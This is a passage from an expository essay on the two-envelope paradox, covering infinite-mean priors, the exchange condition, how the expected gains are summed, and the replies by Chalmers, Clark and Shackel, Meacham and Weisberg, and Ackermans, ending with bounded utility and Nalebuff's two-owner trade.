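In the border case, the prior has an infinite mean, but switching is not profitable at every amount. Even so, the player never loses on average by switching. Tyler applies Brams and Kilgour's condition to another prior with an infinite mean, under which switching is often a clear mistake.

This prior is the step density described earlier, which is constant between powers of ten and drops by a factor of 100 at each one. The larger amount, L, has density 10^(−2k−1) from 10^k up to 10^(k+1), for k = 0, 1, 2, .... L has a 90 percent chance of falling between $1 and $10, a 9 percent chance of falling between $10 and $100, a 0.9 percent chance of falling between $100 and $1,000, and so on. These probabilities sum to 1, so the prior is proper. Each range is ten times less likely than the one before, but its amounts are ten times larger, so every range adds the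 same $4.95 to the mean of L, which is therefore infinite.

Yet the player should keep the box at every amount whose double falls in the next range: from $5 to $10, from $50 to $100, from $500 to $1,000 and so on. Switching at these amounts loses about 47 percent of x on average. The player should keep the box in about 28 percent of games. At all other amounts, the player gains on average by switching. The average gain from $1 to $5, for instance, is 50 percent, and below $1 a gain is guaranteed.

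The mean depends on how much probability the prior gives to very large amounts. The exchange condition is stricter because it limits how far the prior can fall at each doubling. The step density falls slowly enough overall to have an infinite mean, but it falls only at the powers of ten, and each drop is too steep for switching to pay there.

### A million rounds

Kilgour returned to the problem with Nelson Blachman in a 2001 article, "Elusive Optimality in the Box Problem", to which Tyler traces the term "exchange condition". According to the abstract published by the Mathematical Association of America, for some priors the best decision "seems to be" to trade whatever the first box holds. The article explains how this conclusion arises and illustrates how elusive the best decision is with a simulation of a million rounds.

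In a million rounds with the (2/3)^k prior, the player would find $2 about 278,000 times. If they switched each of those times, the amount in the other box would almost certainly average within a cent of the predicted $2.20. The gain from switching is therefore real and easy to observe at small amounts.

The average gain of 10 percent from switching becomes harder to observe as the amounts grow. The player would find $1,048,576 (2^20 dollars) only about 125 times, and a little over $1 billion about twice. Over 125 rounds, the average gain could easily be 4 percent or 16 percent instead of 10.

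These rare rounds nevertheless dominate the total. In more than half of all rounds the smaller amount is $1 or $2, but there is about an even chance that in at least one of the million it is $34 billion or more. A single round like that shifts the average difference between always switching and always keeping by at least $34,000 per round. Which strategy it favours depends only on which box the player happened to open first. A player who always switches and one who always keeps are therefore equally likely to be ahead after a million rounds, even though switching has a positive expected gain whatever amount they find in the first box.

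## Does an always-switch prior give a reason to switch?

Under the (2/3)^k prior, switching has a positive expected gain at every amount, yet a player who always switches is no more likely to come out ahead than one who always keeps. The puzzle can be written as an argument:

1. Whatever amount x the player finds, switching raises their expected winnings.
2. If an option is better given each possible x, it is better before the player knows x.
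3. So a player with a closed box should switch.
4. The boxes are interchangeable, so the same reasoning about the amount in the other box shows that the player should keep the first one.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. The random pick guarantees that the boxes are interchangeable, so the mistake must be in step 1 or 2.

### Bruss against Brams and Kilgour

The probabilist Thomas Bruss argued in 1996, as Bruss and Rüschendorf report, that the 5x/4 calculation behind step 1 is only a fallacy of notation, because it uses one symbol for both a fixed amount and a random quantity. Brams and Kilgour held that the paradox can be stated correctly, and then resolved, once S has a prior. The two sides exchanged letters in *The Mathematical Scientist* in 1998.

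They were partly discussing different arguments. Bruss's objection applies to the version without a prior. Under the (2/3)^k prior, a player calculates each conditional expected gain from a definite amount, such as $8, so no symbol changes meaning. Bruss seems to have accepted this by 2000, since he and Rüschendorf state the exchange condition in their article and say that examples are easy to construct.

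Bruss and Rüschendorf still saw "no place for a paradox" in a game with real payoffs, since both boxes have infinite expected values. They thought the puzzle remained as a problem about prediction. Given the amount in either box, the best estimate of the amount in the other is larger.

### Adding up the gains

Step 2 is valid when the overall average gain is defined, because it is then the average of the conditional gains and must be positive if they all are. Under an always-switch prior, the overall average gain is undefined, because the total depends on the order in which one adds the gains and losses.

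Take the (2/3)^k prior and group the results by the amount in the opened box. Finding $1 contributes 1/6 of a dollar, a certain gain of $1 in one game out of six. Finding $2 contributes a gain of $2 with probability 1/9 and a loss of $1 with probability 1/6. That loss exactly cancels the gain at $1. The loss at $4 then cancels the gain at $2, and so on up the chain. After all the amounts up to 2^N dollars, only the last gain is left, which is

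(1/6)(4/3)^N.

This is 53 cents at $16 and $2.96 at $1,024, and grows without limit. But if one adds the same gains and losses pair by pair, every pair contributes zero, because the player is equally likely to gain S or lose S. Grouping them by the amount in the *other* box leaves an uncancelled loss each time, and the total falls without limit.

In *The Two-envelope Paradox* (2000), Clark and Shackel compared these three groupings and gave a prior, which they owed to Robert Black, for which all three totals are finite. Tyler credits this same prior, discussed in the previous section, to Meacham and Weisberg's reply, *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox* (2003).

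| Gains grouped by | (2/3)^k prior | Black's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in the opened box | rises without limit | +58 cents |
| Amount in the other box | falls without limit | −58 cents |
| Pair of amounts | 0 | 0 |

If S had a finite mean, the one uncancelled term would shrink to zero and all three totals would agree. Under an always-switch prior, that term can't shrink, because each pair contributes more to the mean than the pair below it.

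Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, proves that the overall expected gain is zero if it is defined at all. It is undefined whenever S has an infinite mean. Switching gains S half the time and loses S half the time, so the gains and the losses each add up to infinity, and infinity minus infinity has no value. (Ackermans also says that this happens only under always-switch priors, which is too strong. The step density described earlier has an infinite mean too, and it often tells the player to keep the box.)

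### Can one compare infinite expected values?

Schilling answers the puzzle by pointing out that both boxes have infinite expected payoffs, so it "makes no sense" to say that switching gives a higher one. This is correct about the expected values, but it doesn't rule out every comparison between the boxes. Bruss and Rüschendorf give an example in which one amount has an infinite mean and the other is always 10 more, so the second is plainly the better choice.

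The philosopher David Chalmers at first gave an answer much like Schilling's. In *The Two-Envelope Paradox* (1994), he argued that two infinite expected values can each seem to exceed the other without contradiction, because infinity behaves strangely. According to a note added later, this resolves the "numerical" paradox but not the "decision-theoretic" one of what the player should do.

Chalmers (2002) rejects step 2 directly in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, using a game without the doubling rule. For each of two envelopes separately, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and puts in 2^n dollars if that happens on toss n. Each envelope has an infinite expected value, but the amount x that a player finds on opening one is always finite, so switching seems better at every x. A player who finds $1,024 has a 99.8 percent chance of losing by switching, but the expected gain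 is infinite. Yet nobody would take this as a reason to swap the envelopes before opening either.

Any particular amount is disappointing next to an infinite average, and a player who knows this in advance has learned nothing that favours one envelope. The example is persuasive because the amounts in the two envelopes are unrelated, so a mistake about halves and doubles can't explain the apparent reason to switch. Chalmers suggests that step 2 may hold when all the expected values are finite, and leaves open how far it holds otherwise.

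Broome (1995), in *The two-envelope paradox*, had already connected the puzzle to the St Petersburg game and concluded that nobody had solved it satisfactorily. Clark and Shackel say that one of Broome's examples was the same (2/3)^k prior, but they think the comparison with St Petersburg is misleading. They suppose that the player gets nothing for keeping the first envelope and, on switching, only receives the gain or pays the loss. Neither infinite payoff is then on offer, but the three groupings still give different results. Norton, in *Paradoxes For Probability*, also distinguishes the St Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected utility, from the exchange paradox, which has an ill-defined one.

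Ackermans finds five ways of getting from step 1 to a recommendation to switch. One depends on the claim that the other box has the higher expected value, which is false because both expected values are infinite. The other four rely on decision rules that Ackermans considers doubtful. Under one of these rules, from the philosopher Alan Hájek, people should not choose an option if they are certain that a rational future self will wish they had chosen the other, unless this is true of both options.

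Ackermans takes the puzzle as evidence against Hájek's rule, but the rule's exception may already cover it, because a player who will look only in the box they end up with is certain to regret either choice. The rule favours switching only if the player will see the contents of the first box whether or not they switch.

### Should a player who has looked still switch?

Rejecting step 2 doesn't affect step 1. Meacham and Weisberg conclude that a player who has looked should switch. If she sees $8, switching has only two possible results, and their average is a finite gain. If the box is closed, switching has infinitely many possible results and no defined average, so standard decision theory does not rank the options. Meacham and Weisberg see no inconsistency between the two verdicts.

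Clark and Shackel disagree, holding that the player should be indifferent both before and after looking, unless the box holds the smallest possible amount. They argue that the pair-by-pair total of zero is correct because only that grouping always includes both ways of placing each pair in the boxes. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this argument would persuade only someone who already agreed, and that if symmetry shows that the closed boxes are equally good, it does so without any need to choose between totals.

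Clark and Shackel support indifference after looking by imagining thousands of games in which the player pays to switch each time. The fee is a quarter of the expected gain, or $1 if the player finds $1. They say that always switching will probably lose money, and that this becomes more likely with more games. But a few very large pairs determine the result of a long run, and the fees are small by comparison. The chance of ending behind therefore stays only a little above one half, however many games the player plays.

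Clark and Shackel also accept that switching probably shows an average gain across the games in which the player finds $2. That seems to concede that a player who has found $2 has a reason to switch, since the player is in one of those games.

In their rejoinder, *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, Clark and Shackel base their argument on how the envelopes were filled. In a second game, someone fills the player's envelope first, then puts half or double that amount in the other, with odds that depend on the first amount. With Black's prior, a player who finds $4 can expect $4.44 in the other envelope. Clark and Shackel say that switching is rational in this game and gains 58 cents on average, but that the player should be indifferent in the original game.

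But each possible result has the same probability in both games. For example, the player's envelope holds $4 and the other holds $8 with probability 11/96 in both. Someone could also fill the other envelope first without changing any of these probabilities, and by Clark and Shackel's reasoning the player should then refuse to switch. In Nalebuff's coin game, the order of filling matters because it changes the probabilities. Here it changes neither the possible amounts nor their probabilities, so it is hard to see why it should affect the decision.

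A player can also benefit from step 1 without switching at every amount. Under the (2/3)^k prior, suppose the player switches at amounts up to 2^N dollars and keeps anything larger. This gains an average of (1/6)(4/3)^N dollars more than always keeping, the same expression as before. The average is well defined because the player switches at only finitely many amounts. The average gain per game is $2.96 with a cut-off of $1,024 and $52.56 with a cut-off of $1,048,576.

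All of this gain comes from one pair. With a cut-off of $1,024, a player who faces $1,024 and $2,048 always ends up with $2,048. For every other pair, the player either switches from both amounts or keeps both, which gains nothing on average. Raising the cut-off always increases the average gain, so there is no best cut-off. But with no cut-off, the player switches from both amounts in every pair, so their winnings follow the same distribution as if they had always kept the first box.

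The gain from a very high cut-off is also almost impossible to collect. With a cut-off of 2^40 dollars, or about $1.1 trillion, the gain averages nearly $16,600 per game, but the pair that produces it turns up about three times in 100 million games. Gill makes a similar point with a prior cut off so high that a million draws would hardly ever reach the limit. Everything is then finite, and switching still looks favourable at almost every amount the player will see, but Gill calls the gain illusory and concludes that expected value is no guide to the decision. This is a good objection to relying on the $16,600, but a much weaker one to switching at $2, where the gain is easy to observe.

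### Bounded and logarithmic utility

Economists usually avoid the puzzle by assuming that utility is bounded, so that no sum of money is worth more than a fixed limit. Expected utility is then finite, and the symmetry proof from the previous section rules out any prior that recommends switching at every amount. Nalebuff gives a reason to distrust infinite expected utility: if a game offered it, a person should pay any price for even a tiny chance to play.

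For example, suppose a player values each dollar equally up to $1 million and has no use for more. Under the (2/3)^k prior, this player should still switch at every amount up to $524,288. At $1,048,576 they have nothing to gain and a 3/5 chance of dropping to $524,288, so they should keep the box. Above that they are indifferent, because both possible amounts in the other box exceed $1 million. The expected loss from switching at $1,048,576 cancels the expected gains at all smaller amounts.

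But the limit changes the advice in fewer than one game in a thousand. Gill considers bounded utility "too cheap" a solution for this sort of reason. Expected value can be a poor guide to the results of any realistic number of games even when every quantity is finite.

A player with logarithmic utility, who values every doubling equally, should switch only when the chance of doubling is above 1/2. The chance can't be above 1/2 at every x, because the player picked the box at random, which makes the average chance of doubling over all the amounts they might find 1/2. No prior can therefore give this player a reason to switch at every x, even if their expected utility is infinite.

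But logarithmic utility has no upper limit, and a host who knows the player's utility can rebuild the puzzle by doubling utility instead of money. If $2 is worth one unit of utility, then $4 is worth two, $16 four, $256 eight and $65,536 sixteen. The larger amount in each pair is now the square of the smaller. If the host chooses among these pairs with the same (2/3)^k probabilities, a player who finds $256 has a 3/5 chance of $16 in the other box and a 2/5 chance of $65,536. The average utility of the other box is (3/5)(4) + (2/5)(16) = 8.8 units, which is 10 percent more than the 8 units from keeping the $256.

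The same construction works for any utility that rises continuously from zero without limit. The host replaces $1, $2, $4 and so on with sums worth one unit of utility, two units, four units and so on. If utility is bounded, the doubling eventually requires more utility than any sum can provide.

### Two owners who must both agree

In Nalebuff's column, two people each own one envelope, look inside privately and trade only if both agree. Requiring both to agree changes the decision even under an ordinary prior. Under the four-pair prior, for example, no envelope holds more than $16. An owner who finds $8 and ignores the other person's decision expects to gain $2 by trading. But the other owner has $4 or $16, and anyone with $16 will refuse because they must have the larger amount. The owner of $8 can therefore trade only with someone who has $4, and should refuse too.

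The same reasoning then applies to an owner of $4. An owner of $8 won't trade, so the only possible partner has $2, and the owner of $4 refuses. An owner of $2 can likewise trade only with someone who has $1, and refuses. The owner of $1 would gladly trade but never finds a partner, so no trade takes place.

Nalebuff credits the economist Hal Varian with first proposing a solution based on an upper limit. The owners don't have to agree on the limit. If one believes that no envelope can hold more than $1,000 and the other puts the limit at $3,000, both accept $3,000 as an upper limit, and the reasoning can start from there. (Nalebuff's footnote gives the shared limit as $1,000, but the second owner doesn't accept that figure.) Each owner must also be confident that the other will follow the reasoning through.

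Under an always-switch prior there is no highest amount, so nobody is certain to refuse and the chain of refusals can't start. If the envelopes hold $4 and $8 under the (2/3)^k prior, the owner of $4 expects the other envelope to hold $4.40 on average, and the owner of $8 expects $8.80. Their expectations add up to $13.20, although the envelopes contain only $12. If both owners trade at every amount, neither learns anything from the other's agreement, and both still expect to gain.

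The owners can disagree in this way because each has seen a different amount. Geanakoplos's argument shows that with a shared prior and finite expected utility, they could not both expect to gain at every amount they might find. That argument doesn't apply here because the average gain before they look is undefined.

A third person could make money from the owners' willingness to trade. If each pays a quarter of their expected gain as a fee, the owner of $4 pays 10 cents and the owner of $8 pays 20 cents. Both consider the trade worthwhile, but together they are certain to lose 30 cents.
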